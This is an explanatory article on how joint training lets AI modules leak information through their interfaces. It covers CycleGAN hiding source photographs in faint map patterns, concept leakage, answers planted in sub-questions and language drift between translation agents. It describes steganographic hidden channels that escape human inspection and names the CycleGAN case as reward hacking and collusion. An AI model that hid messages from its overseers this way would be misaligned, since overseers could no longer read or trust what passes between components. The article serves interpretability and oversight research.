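# How joint training erodes the boundaries between AI modules

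## What a module boundary promises and how training reaches across it

Engineers often build an AI system out of modules, parts that each have their own intended job, inputs and outputs. The interface between two modules is what one passes to the other, such as a sentence, an image, a list of facts or a vector of numbers. In a voice assistant, for example, a speech recogniser turns the spoken words "set an alarm for six a.m." into a transcript, and a language-understanding module turns the transcript into a command (create a notification) with its details (an alarm, at six a.m.). The transcript is the interface, and anyone can read it. *Speech To Semantics* (Rao, Raju and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to describe how assistants such as Amazon's Alexa work.

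Engineers traditionally train the two modules separately, the recogniser on recordings with known transcripts and the understanding module on text with known commands. In joint training, also called end-to-end training, they update two or more modules together to improve a loss or reward computed from the final result. Such a loss is called the task loss, and here it is some measure of wrong commands. Joint fine-tuning is joint training of modules already trained separately. A frozen module's parameters stay fixed while other parts train. Rao and colleagues first trained the recogniser, then froze it while the understanding module learned to use its output, and finally fine-tuned both together, so that errors of understanding changed the recogniser too.

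Developers train modules jointly to improve performance. *Do as I mean, not as I say* (Rao, Dheram and colleagues, 2021) used 500,000 test utterances to compare several ways of improving modules that had first been trained separately. Further training of the recogniser on word errors alone cut word errors by 9.40% and errors of meaning by only 1.59%. Joint training cut word errors by less, 6.53%, but errors of meaning by more, 6.73%. The joint system also had a richer interface than plain text, so joint training may not account for the whole difference. When the researchers kept the text interface and only changed the recogniser's training to also penalise errors of meaning, those errors fell by 3.97%. Joint training does not always produce the most accurate system. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) reports better final results from training the speech encoder separately before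 connecting it to a language model.

### What people rely on a boundary for

A modular guarantee is a property that people rely on because the boundary is there. Four of them matter here.

- The message is readable. A person can open the transcript and see what the recogniser passed on.
- Its meaning is fixed. "Six" stands for six in every request, and still does after the next update.
- It is the only route. Everything the understanding module receives about the recording comes through the transcript, so a person who has read it has seen all that could have shaped the command.
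- Each part can stand alone for testing or replacement. An engineer can check the recogniser against human transcripts, or swap in a better one, without touching the rest.

*Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for the second. The post imagines a customer and a sculptor who number the possible statues and then trade by sending numbers. This works only while "1" always means the same statue. If it does, anyone who learns the code can read every message, and can also edit one and predict the result. Such an edit is called an intervention when someone makes it to test whether the output changes in the way the message's meaning implies. If someone replaces "six" with "seven" in the transcript, the alarm should move by an hour. If it doesn't, either the word no longer means what it seems to mean or the time is arriving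 some other way.

Software engineers value the fourth guarantee most. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that strong boundaries make isolated changes possible and that machine learning tends to erode them. If one model feeds another a slightly wrong signal, the second can fit itself to the error, so that correcting the signal later makes the system worse. They call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It applies even to modules that different teams train at different times, without joint training.

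A boundary can fail in several ways. Leakage is information in an interface beyond its intended meaning. If the receiving module uses leaked information that a person reading the interface does not see, the leak is a hidden channel, and it is steganographic if the message looks ordinary. Drift is a change during training in what the contents of an interface mean. A bypass is a route by which information reaches a later module without passing through the intended interface. The Alexa systems had a bypass by design. In both papers' joint models, the understanding module received each word piece together with a vector from a hidden layer of the recogniser, and no user or auditor reads that vector. These models still print a transcript, and the 2020 paper calls them interpretable for that reason, but the transcript no longer records everything that crosses the boundary.

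Makers of self-driving cars disagree about how much modularity to give up. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that an explicit modular design was "so much easier to debug", but Tesla dropped that design anyway. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi now develop networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo uses a partly modular design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that pass learned vectors to each other, with training signals running through the whole model, and explicit objects and road elements alongside the vectors for safety checks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate layer checks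 every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. That layer can reject a bad path even if people can't interpret the learned vectors, so it protects the system's output but doesn't secure the interfaces inside it. Some people also propose modular designs as a way to make far more capable AI safe, which makes it more important to know what joint training does to a boundary.

### How the final loss reaches an earlier module

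Call the earlier module f, the sender, and the later one g, the receiver. An input x produces a message z = f(x), and the receiver turns it into an output ŷ = g(z). The loss L measures how far ŷ is from the right answer, and θ stands for the sender's parameters. If the message consists of continuous numbers, the chain rule of calculus gives the sender's correction:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂ŷ) · (∂ŷ/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

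The gradient of the loss L with respect to the sender's parameters θ is the product of three factors: how the loss changes with the output, how the output changes with the message, and how the message changes with θ. Training repeatedly moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers L. The middle factor is the receiver's current sensitivity to each number in the message. If the output depends on the third decimal place of some number, the sender gets a correction for that decimal place, whatever a person takes the number to mean.

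Words do not allow this. There is no small step from "six" to "seven", so there is no derivative with respect to the message. Search engines and calls to other programs break the chain in the same way, and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of systems with several interacting components, gives this as the reason they need other training methods. One such method treats the sender as a source of random messages. Let p(z|x) be the probability that it sends z on input x, and R the reward that the whole system then earns. The score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE, is

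∇E[R] = E[R ∇ log p(z|x)]

where E is the average over messages the sender might send and ∇ the gradient in the sender's parameters. The derivation is short. The expected reward is the sum over all messages of p(z|x) · R(z), and for this update the receiver stays as it is, so the sender's parameters enter only through p. Since ∇p equals p · ∇ log p, differentiating the sum gives an average again, this time of R · ∇ log p. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, set out both methods and compare them. The score-function gradient needs nothing from the rest of the system except the reward that each sampled message earned. In exchange it is usually noisier than the chain rule, and the noise grows with the size of the message. Subtracting an average reward from R reduces it.

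So the sender tries a message, the system runs to the end, a single number comes back, and training makes that message more likely if the number was good. Suppose the recogniser is choosing between "six" and "sick" for the same sound, with probability p for "six", and a single parameter sets the odds between the two. The formula then works out to

p(1 − p) · (reward after "six" − reward after "sick")

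At p = 0.6, with reward 1 for a correct alarm and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient is 0.24 in favour of "six". Suppose the understanding module has learned to set the alarm for six in both cases. The two rewards are then equal and the gradient is zero, so training no longer favours the right word. If "sick" happens to work slightly better, because "six" also appears in requests for six eggs, training favours "sick". Passing text between two modules blocks the chain rule, but training still favours whichever word earns more reward.

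Current systems use this route. *Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback* (2025) samples several transcripts for each recording and rewards the recogniser according to the probability a language model assigns each one in context. The language model has no access to the sound, so a fluent mishearing can score well. The method also mixes in the recogniser's own score, which works against this.

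*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) measures what happens to the division of labour between language models when the reward depends only on the final answer. In one system, a larger model saw the question and its supporting passages and was meant to split the question into sub-questions, which a much smaller model would answer. Before training, 14% of the sub-questions contained the answer to the whole question. Afterwards 60% did, and most of the rise came suddenly, with the rate tripling within a single pass over the data. The small model had little left to do but copy. Adding a penalty that held the larger model to its assigned role removed 86% of the gain in accuracy, though this share depends on the penalty's strength, and accuracy partly recovered at the highest strength tested. Anyone who reads the sub-questions can find the leaked answers, but the accuracy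 figures don't reveal them.

In their other system, a reader model was supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. The researchers swapped in passages that implied the opposite answer. Before training, the reader changed its answer to match 86% of the time. After training, it did so 54% of the time, close to the 51% they would expect from a reader that ignored the passage. It had learned to answer from facts stored in its own parameters, which an intervention like this swap can reveal but inspecting the passage cannot.

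### Why the task loss leaves meaning open

Both gradients pass on only what affects the final result. Many different codes for the message lead to the same final result, and a loss on the output cannot tell them apart. Let T be any invertible relabelling of messages, with T⁻¹ as its reverse. Replace the sender f by "f, then T", and the receiver g by "T⁻¹, then g". For every input x,

g(T⁻¹(T(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

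The relabelling and its reverse cancel, so the new pair computes the same function as the old one, with the same errors and the same task loss. In the voice assistant, T could swap "six" and "seven". The recogniser would then output "seven" whenever the user says six, the understanding module would treat "seven" as six, and alarms would still go off at the right time. The swap would mislead only people who read the transcript and engineers who replace one of the two modules.

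Such relabellings are easy to make inside neural networks. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives the simplest case: swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the function. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) covers the linear case. If a layer sends a vector z and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix A, then sending Qz instead, for any invertible matrix Q, makes no difference once A becomes AQ⁻¹. The paper also proves that a linear rule that uses only some of the numbers in z almost always loses that property after a random Q. A relabelling can therefore make a message harder to read without losing information. Suppose a message contains a pedestrian's distance and speed, and the sender transmits their sum and difference instead. The receiver can still recover the distance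 and speed by adding and subtracting, but someone who edits the first number now changes both.

*Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, another LessWrong post, describes a thought experiment in which two electronic components in series are trained only so that the pair as a whole passes on a digital signal correctly. At the input, 0 to 1.2 volts means logical 0 and 3.5 to 5 volts means logical 1, and the output must carry the same logical value. Between the components, the system may settle on a different code, such as below 0.5 or above 4.6 volts for 0, and 2.6 to 3.8 volts for 1. The end-to-end behaviour is still correct, but 0 now has two separate voltage bands, so the second component has to do more than undo a one-to-one relabelling. If an engineer then replaced the first component with a textbook part that sends 5 volts for logical 1, the second component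 would read it as 0.

The post is a conceptual story and reports no experiment. Its claim, which is a guess, is that training will pick a code that a near-maximal number of parameter settings can implement. Once the voltages allowed between the two components are fixed, the settings for each component can be counted separately, and the logarithms of the two counts add up. A commenter objected that real networks use up nearly all their spare capacity, so few settings fit any demanding task. The relabelling argument does not depend on whether the guess is right. If it is right, a readable code will emerge only where it is also one of the easiest to implement, and there is no general reason to expect that.

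Codes with equal loss are not equally likely in practice. Modules that were first trained separately start with a meaningful code, and relabelling alone does not lower the loss. But if some other pressure changes that code, the task loss does not restore it. Designers can add a loss that does. Rao and colleagues kept a transcription loss in their 2021 joint training, which would penalise swapping "six" and "seven". When they trained without human transcripts, they used the recogniser's own best transcript as a reference to keep it from forgetting how to transcribe, and word errors fell by 1 to 2%. Freezing the receiver also prevents relabelling, because the receiver cannot learn T⁻¹, though the sender can still learn to plant answers. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search and write reports, finds that most work trains the module that plans the queries and keeps components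 such as retrieval fixed.

Glasmachers (2017) pointed out in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that the designer's diagram suggests a role for each module, but nothing in joint training enforces it. Joint training does produce some kind of specialisation, but the layers take on whatever roles lower the loss. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck Through Layer-Role Differentiation*, found that these roles are more distinct under end-to-end training than when each layer trains on its own loss.

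### Two bits through one number

Relabelling costs nothing and gains nothing. Leakage can bring a gain, and a small example shows when. Each input contains two independent fair bits, c and d. The sender's job is to report a single number, the probability that c is 1. The receiver must name one of four classes, one for each combination of c and d. Training minimises

task loss + λ · concept loss

where the concept loss penalises wrong reports about c and λ is its weight. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the joint loss for models with human-named concepts in this form. Both losses here are cross-entropies, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the truth, in units called nats.

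A sender that does its job reports 0 or 1. The receiver then knows c and has to guess d, which costs ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Alternatively the sender can shade its report according to d:

| | Plain report | Coarse code | Fine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, d = 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| c = 0, d = 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| c = 1, d = 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| c = 1, d = 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Average concept loss | 0 | 0.308 | 0.015 |
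| Task loss | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak pays while λ is below | – | 2.25 | 46 |

Under every code the reported probability is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. In the coarse code the concept loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for half the inputs and −ln 0.6 = 0.511 for the other half, which averages 0.308. The receiver can distinguish all four values, so the task loss drops from 0.693 to 0. The leak therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is less than 0.693/0.308, or about 2.25. With the fine code this threshold rises to about 46. A person inspecting the fine code would see reports of c that are always correct and close to 0 or 1.

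Sending ε or 2ε for c = 0, with the values mirrored for c = 1, adds about 1.5ε to the penalty before weighting, so leaking lowers the total loss for any weight λ up to roughly 0.46/ε. Since some ε is small enough to meet this condition for any finite λ, a heavier penalty shrinks the signal without removing it. This calculation compares end states and doesn't show whether training would reach them, but Parisini and colleagues measured a similar pattern. Leakage in their models fell as λ rose and then levelled off above zero, and weights above about 10 often damaged learning of the task.

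Noise, by contrast, sets a minimum size for a usable signal. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every report, a receiver that already knew c could still guess d correctly 93% of the time from the coarse code, but only 52% of the time from the fine one. To convey d reliably despite the noise, the sender must spread its values further apart, which makes the penalty large. This works only if the report stays between 0 and 1. If the interface instead carries log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit, the sender can use 10 and 20 for the two values of d. Both mean near-certainty about c, noise of 0.1 is negligible beside the gap, and leaking remains worthwhile up to a λ of about 30,000. Parisini and colleagues found more persistent leakage in models that pass log-odds than in models that pass probabilities.

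Rounding to 0 or 1 removes the shading, since 0.01 and 0.02 both become 0, and the task loss returns to 0.693. With a single concept, joint training then has no other way to carry d, but with dozens of concepts it could still do so by sacrificing the accuracy of an unimportant one. The models that Parisini and colleagues treat as free of leakage by construction combine rounding with separate training of the two modules. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this combination lowers performance because the modules cannot communicate during training.

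*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the named concepts are rarely sufficient for the task in practice, and that some leakage is then benign and often necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable by hand. The two-bit example fits the claim about insufficient concepts, since c alone cannot identify the class. A designer could remove the need for leakage by adding d to the interface as a second named concept, but would have to know about d beforehand.

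## Image translators that hid the source picture in their output

In 2017 researchers found a code much like the fine code of the two-bit example in the output of a real system, CycleGAN, which turns pictures of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras or aerial photographs into street maps. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for tasks where there are no matching pairs to learn from. It can learn from a set of photographs and a set of maps that don't correspond to each other.

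### Two generators and two discriminators

CycleGAN trains four networks together. Let x be a photograph and y a map.

- The generator G turns a photograph into a map.
- The generator F turns a map into a photograph.
- The discriminator D_Y receives real maps and maps from G, and estimates how likely each one is to be real.
- The discriminator D_X does the same for photographs.

The adversarial loss for maps is

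E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

where E is an average over the training images. Training adjusts D_Y to raise this number and G to lower it, so G gets better at producing maps that D_Y cannot tell from real ones. (In practice Zhu and colleagues used a squared-error version, which trains more stably.) F and D_X have a matching loss for photographs.

This loss checks only whether an image looks like a map. G could satisfy it by answering every photograph of one town with a convincing map of another. The designers therefore added a second requirement, that a picture translated there and back should return unchanged. The cycle-consistency loss is

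L_cyc = E_x‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E_y‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The generators minimise the two adversarial losses plus λ · L_cyc, with λ set to 10.

G turns the photograph into a map and F turns the map back into a photograph, so G is the sender, F is the receiver and the map is the interface. Zhu and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through an intermediate representation and rebuilds it, except that here the intermediate representation has to be a picture of the other kind. The hope was that the map would carry the photograph's content the way maps do, with buildings drawn as buildings and roads as roads. Their paper shows rebuilt pictures that closely match the originals, including aerial photographs. In hindsight that match is suspicious, because nobody could redraw the photograph from a street map,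 which leaves out roof colours and most trees.

### Finding the signal

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs (passes over the data). They then tested it on new photographs, one of which showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was plain grey at that spot, but the photograph that F rebuilt from the map showed the dots again. F receives only the map, so the map had to contain information about the dots. They noticed the same effect with nearly every photograph and with other datasets.

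To locate them, the researchers applied adaptive histogram equalization, which stretches the contrast around each pixel. This revealed a fine pattern in areas of the generated map that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way lacked the pattern, which was high-frequency, meaning that it varied from one pixel to the next.

They then measured how much the rebuilt photograph depended on it, by adding random noise z to the map before F received it:

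V = E‖F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))‖₁

Averaged over 50 photographs, V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Nobody would notice such a change in the map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changed the brightness of neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in the faint pattern, and that F was fairly insensitive to the broad shapes a person would see as the map.

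In another test, the researchers edited a tree onto a grass field in two copies of a photograph, at a different place in each. Each edit changed the generated map slightly. When they added both changes to the original map, F turned the result into a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws, so the faint signals were roughly additive. But adding one of these changes to the map of a different scene did not reliably produce a tree. The code depended on its surroundings, so a fixed key that matched one pattern to a tree would not have decoded it.

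### Why the two losses together favour hiding

Suppose a roof pixel is black (0) in half of the photographs that share the same map and white (1) in the other half. If the map doesn't show which, F has an average error of 0.5 whatever shade it picks. With λ = 10, that adds 5 to the loss. If G darkens the corresponding map pixel by 0.01 whenever the roof pixel is black, F can learn to tell the two cases apart, and the 5 drops to 0. The other half of the cycle loss, which starts from real maps, may rise because G now adds faint marks when it redraws them, but by no more than 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The only other increase in the loss comes from the discriminator, and only if it detects the 0.01 shift.

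The cycle loss penalises leaving the dots out, and the adversarial loss penalises drawing them visibly, because real maps have no dots on roofs. A faint signal satisfies both. Chu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in entropy, roughly the amount of variety in each collection: many photographs correspond to one map, so no one-to-one translation exists. Better detection would help in principle, since the contrast test shows that generated maps do differ from real ones. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) suggests that the discriminator misses the signal because it never receives a real and a generated picture of the same content to compare.

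Chu and colleagues also connected the code to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong or chosen output. They picked a target photograph x* and an unrelated map, and adjusted the map step by step to minimise ‖F(y) − x*‖. An invisible change to almost any starting map was enough to make F output the target. The cycle loss has the same form, with G producing the altered map, so training CycleGAN amounts to training G to make adversarial examples for F. It also trains F to respond to them, and the change needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank as training went on. An attacker could exploit the same sensitivity. The argument is not specific to pictures, and researchers have since built the same round trip with a written description in the middle.

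Unequal variety cannot fully explain the hidden information. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another performing the same actions, so each image had exactly one counterpart. The reconstructions were again highly sensitive to faint noise, which suggests a hidden signal even though the visible picture could have carried all the necessary information. Training can settle on a faint code if it is easier to learn than a correct translation.

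### Noise and filters

Slight noise destroys the signal in a trained model, so one remedy is to add noise during training so that a faint code doesn't help. Bashkirova and colleagues added noise to each translated image before passing it to the second generator. As an alternative, they used an additional discriminator that receives an original and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify the reconstruction.

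They tested both on frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which the first generator had to turn into label maps with one flat colour per type of object. In one example the untreated system labelled a car as building and tree, and still rebuilt the car perfectly. To measure how much reconstructions depended on hidden information, the researchers replaced every colour in the label map with the nearest one from the official palette and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. This rounding leaves the visible labels unchanged, so the error should barely rise if the system hides nothing in the map. The rise was 27.4 for plain CycleGAN, 9.2 with noise and 11.4 with the extra discriminator. For aerial photographs and maps the figures were 21.8, 12.3 and 7.5.

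The game result is hard to attribute to noise alone, because the treated models also trained with a smaller weight on the cycle loss. The aerial comparison isolates the effect of noise better, because the noise-trained model kept the original weight. Neither remedy removed the leak entirely, and the model with the extra discriminator still hid road markings. The translations didn't improve much either. With noise, average labelling accuracy on the game frames rose from 22.6% to 24.0%, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on matched pairs.

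*Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection* (Löhdefink and Fingscheidt, 2022) compared random noise with rounding. The first generator labelled street scenes from Cityscapes, a driving dataset, by giving each pixel a score for each of 20 classes, and the second rebuilt the scene from those scores. Unlike a standard CycleGAN, the system also learned from correct labels. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, was 39.4% without noise, at most 42.1% with random noise, and 45.1% with every score rounded to one of four levels (2 bits). With only two levels, it fell to 7.7%.

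They think the improvement shows that rounding removed the hidden signal, but the evidence is indirect. Two bits for each of 20 scores make 40 bits per pixel, and an ordinary colour pixel needs only 24, so there was still room for a complete copy of the scene. The reconstructions were also almost as accurate as before, at 25.30 decibels compared with 25.37. Rounding may have made a hidden code harder to learn without making it impossible.

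In medical imaging, a hidden signal can spoil training data. In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues used CycleGAN to make artificial microscope images of cell nuclei. One generator turned masks of randomly drawn ellipses into realistic images, and the other recovered a mask from each image. Each image and its recovered mask then served as a training example for a separate network that finds nuclei. In the worst case, the image showed a single nucleus, though it had plenty of room for more, while the recovered mask contained nearly all of the original ones. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator hardly reacts to missing nuclei, because an image with few of them still looks real.

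Their remedy was a low-pass filter based on the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses. The transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. The researchers set the finest 50% to zero and converted the result back into an image. Only the generator computing the reconstruction received the filtered image. The discriminators still received the original, so training still rewarded realistic fine texture. They compared the filter with random noise and with a frozen denoising network placed between the generators. The table gives the nucleus finder's scores on real images from the more varied of two datasets, averaged over three runs.

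| Training of the image generator | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | F1, stricter matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 74.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Low-pass filter | 94.0 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Random noise | 87.0 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 44.5 |
| Frozen denoiser | 92.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 | 62.4 |

Precision is the share of reported nuclei that are real, recall is the share of real nuclei that the network finds, and F1 combines the two. The filter mostly improved precision, which fits the diagnosis, since training on masks that include invisible nuclei leads the network to report nuclei that aren't there. Judging by the pictures, noise also removed the hidden signal, but it made training erratic, with a standard deviation of 37 points in F1. The denoiser left some of the signal in place.

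With the filter, the recovered mask matched the visible image, although the image still did not match the original mask. The match with the recovered mask was enough for this purpose, because the training examples used that mask.

### A separate route for what has no match

These remedies make the cycle loss impossible to satisfy when one kind of picture contains something the other has no place for. Chu and colleagues had suggested adding a place for such content, for instance a fourth channel beside the map's three colour channels. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) developed a similar idea for a related problem. Maps carry place names that aerial photographs lack. When an ordinary CycleGAN translates a map to a photograph and back, it hides the names in the photograph. When it translates a photograph to a map, it invents names, because its discriminator was trained on real maps,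 which have them.

StegoGAN splits each generator into an encoder, which turns the image into a grid of features z, and a decoder, which turns features into an image. For a map, a small additional network gives every feature a score M between 0 and 1 for having no counterpart in photographs. The photograph x̂ comes only from the matched part, (1 − M) · z. The rebuilt map is

ŷ = decoder(encoder(x̂ + ε) + M · z)

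where ε is faint noise with an amplitude of 0.01, which destroys anything hidden in the photograph. The names travel openly through the second term instead. When the system practises turning photographs into maps, the generator also receives the unmatched features of a real map, so it has names to draw and no need to make them up. In use it receives none and draws a map without names.

Wu and colleagues built test sets in which any name, motorway or tumour in the output must have been invented by the translator. On French maps, their method put 74.8% of pixels within five brightness steps of the true map, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN. In translation between two types of brain scan, false tumour pixels fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000. These figures measure invented content but not how much hidden signal remains.

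The open route is a bypass, so a penalty on M keeps the unmatched part small. Without the penalty, the network could send everything through that route, and the quality of the generated maps collapsed. People can also inspect the mask, but it is only a rough guide. In the version the researchers chose, it covered 81% of the text on the French maps, but about three quarters of what it marked was not text. The researchers concede that what counts as unmatched is partly subjective.

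### Cycle training in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 finding is now a standard cautionary example. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among 26 surprising results of machine learning, as a case of networks colluding and of reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. The paper uses it to show that reward hacking also happens outside reinforcement learning.

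Developers still use the cycle loss because it preserves the content of the source without needing matched pairs. *CycleDiff* (2025) adds it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *UniCycleFlow*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the two generators with a single network that can be run backwards to reverse the translation. They acknowledge that cycle-trained models may hide unmatched information. Their system still combines an adversarial loss with a cycle loss, and gradients pass through the whole round trip, so a faint code would still lower the loss. Their main measure is FID, a distance between collections of real and generated images (lower is better). Adding the cycle loss to an otherwise similar version improved average FID from 62.0 to 55.9, but FID does not test whether the return trip depends on an invisible signal.

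*Bootstrap Your Generator* (Tewel, Atzmon and colleagues, 2026) uses a cycle to train models that edit images and videos from written instructions. The model makes an edit, then applies the opposite instruction, which should restore the source. In a user study of video editing, people preferred the results to those of models trained on millions of matched pairs more than 75% of the time. A frozen image generator, rather than a discriminator, supplies the training signal for following the instruction. The reverse edit works better when the edited image retains more source information, visible or not, so the model still has an incentive to hide some there. During training, however, the reverse edit receives a finished image from a slowly updated copy of the model, while the gradient passes through a rougher one-step estimate. That mismatch might make a precise hidden code harder to learn.

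Other methods drop the cycle loss. CycleDiffusion, one of the systems compared in *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026), trains a separate diffusion model for each kind of image, with no loss linking the two. Translating an image and then translating it back still approximately recovers the original, because the method's conversion between images and noise is nearly reversible. No loss rewards the models for developing a private code, but the translated image must still contain enough detail to rebuild the source, whether or not a person can see that detail. The method is also slow, taking 400 steps per image tile, while a CycleGAN generator takes one.

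CUT, an older method that *PRISM* (2026) describes, removes the second generator and trains each patch of the output to correspond to the same patch of the source. Because no generator has to rebuild the source from the output, hiding a copy there does not improve the training score. CUT still has the other fault of unpaired translation. In the brain-scan test by Wu and colleagues, it produced 17.0 false tumour pixels per 10,000, not far below CycleGAN's 21.9.

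## Translation agents whose shared English drifted

CycleGAN could hide a photograph in a map because gradients reached every pixel of the map. Joint training can also corrupt an interface made of text, even though gradients can't pass through words this way and anyone can read them. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, showed this with two translation modules that communicate in English. Joint training greatly improved the final translations but ruined the English. Researchers call this language drift, in which a model that first learned from human text stops using words as people do once further training rewards only success at a task.

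### The translation game

The sender translates French into English, and the receiver translates English into German. Lee and colleagues first trained each module separately on TED talks with human translations. They then fine-tuned the pair on Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs with captions in all three languages. During fine-tuning, the receiver translated the sender's English messages into German. This stage used only the French and German captions. The researchers kept the English captions aside so they had a correct sentence to compare with each message.

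They scored both languages with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU measures what share of the translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the human version. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the translation is too short. A good paraphrase can score badly, so a low score doesn't prove that a sentence is wrong, but a large fall on the same captions still suggests that the translations have become worse.

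The receiver learned in the usual way, by raising the probability of the correct German caption. The sender's reward was the logarithm of that probability:

R = log p_B(German caption | English message)

where p_B is the probability according to the receiver. If the correct caption has probability 0.02 after one message and 0.01 after another, the first message earns ln 2, or 0.69, more. Lee and colleagues trained the sender on this reward with the score-function gradient, so sampling words did not block the training signal. Meanwhile the receiver adapted to whatever the sender wrote. Neither update included a term for correct English.

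At first the messages became extremely long and repeated the same word, because the reward did not penalize length. The researchers then limited each message to the length of the French sentence. In the table, the fluency term rewards messages to which a separate language model assigns high probability, and the image term rewards messages that match the photograph. Scores for joint training are averages over three runs.

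| Training on captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Joint, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Joint, with image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Joint, with fluency term | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Joint, with both terms | 24.75 | 28.08 |
| One model from French straight to German | – | 30.73 |

Most of the improvement in German did not require the English to drift. Joint training on the German reward raised the German score by 8.21 points, and training the receiver alone raised it by 6.07, probably because the receiver had learned from talks and needed practice with captions. The other 2.14 points came with a 14.8-point drop in the English score.

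Even that loss was unnecessary, since the systems with both extra terms beat the unconstrained one in both languages. The drifted English was evidently not a better code for producing German. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms help by narrowing the range of languages that training has to search. But the terms also added new data, because the language model behind the fluency scores in the table had trained partly on captions from Flickr30k, the source of Multi30k's photographs. With a language model trained only on Wikipedia, the system still reached 26.88 in German and 21.63 in English, so familiarity with captions cannot explain the whole improvement.

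### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

One caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The jointly trained sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" until it reached the length limit. The receiver produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt, even though the message doesn't contain the word "man". The receiver may have learned to treat "teaching" as "man", or it may have guessed, since men appear in many captions.

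Guessing is less likely to explain another case, in which one model regularly wrote "punk" instead of "child". It did this for 15 of the 35 test captions whose English version contained "child", and the receiver could translate "punk" as the German word for child. No training text linked the two words. This is a relabelling like the swap of "six" and "seven", and nobody designed it.

A fluency term adds β · log p_LM(message) to the reward, where p_LM is the probability of the message according to the language model and β is a weight. The language model receives the message but not the French sentence, so the term doesn't measure whether their meanings match. If the sender swapped "man" and "woman" in every message and the receiver swapped them back, the English would stay about as probable, so the fluency term would not correct the swap.

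For the talks, Lee and colleagues measured how often the sender used the same words as a human translator. The fluency term helped with grammar but hardly at all with content.

| Share of the human translator's words that the sender also used | German reward only | With fluency term | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "a" and "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
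| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

For the caption about the man at the table, the sender trained with the fluency term wrote a nearly grammatical sentence that left out the jacket's colour, and the German translation left it out too. The sender also scattered quotation marks through its messages, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions.

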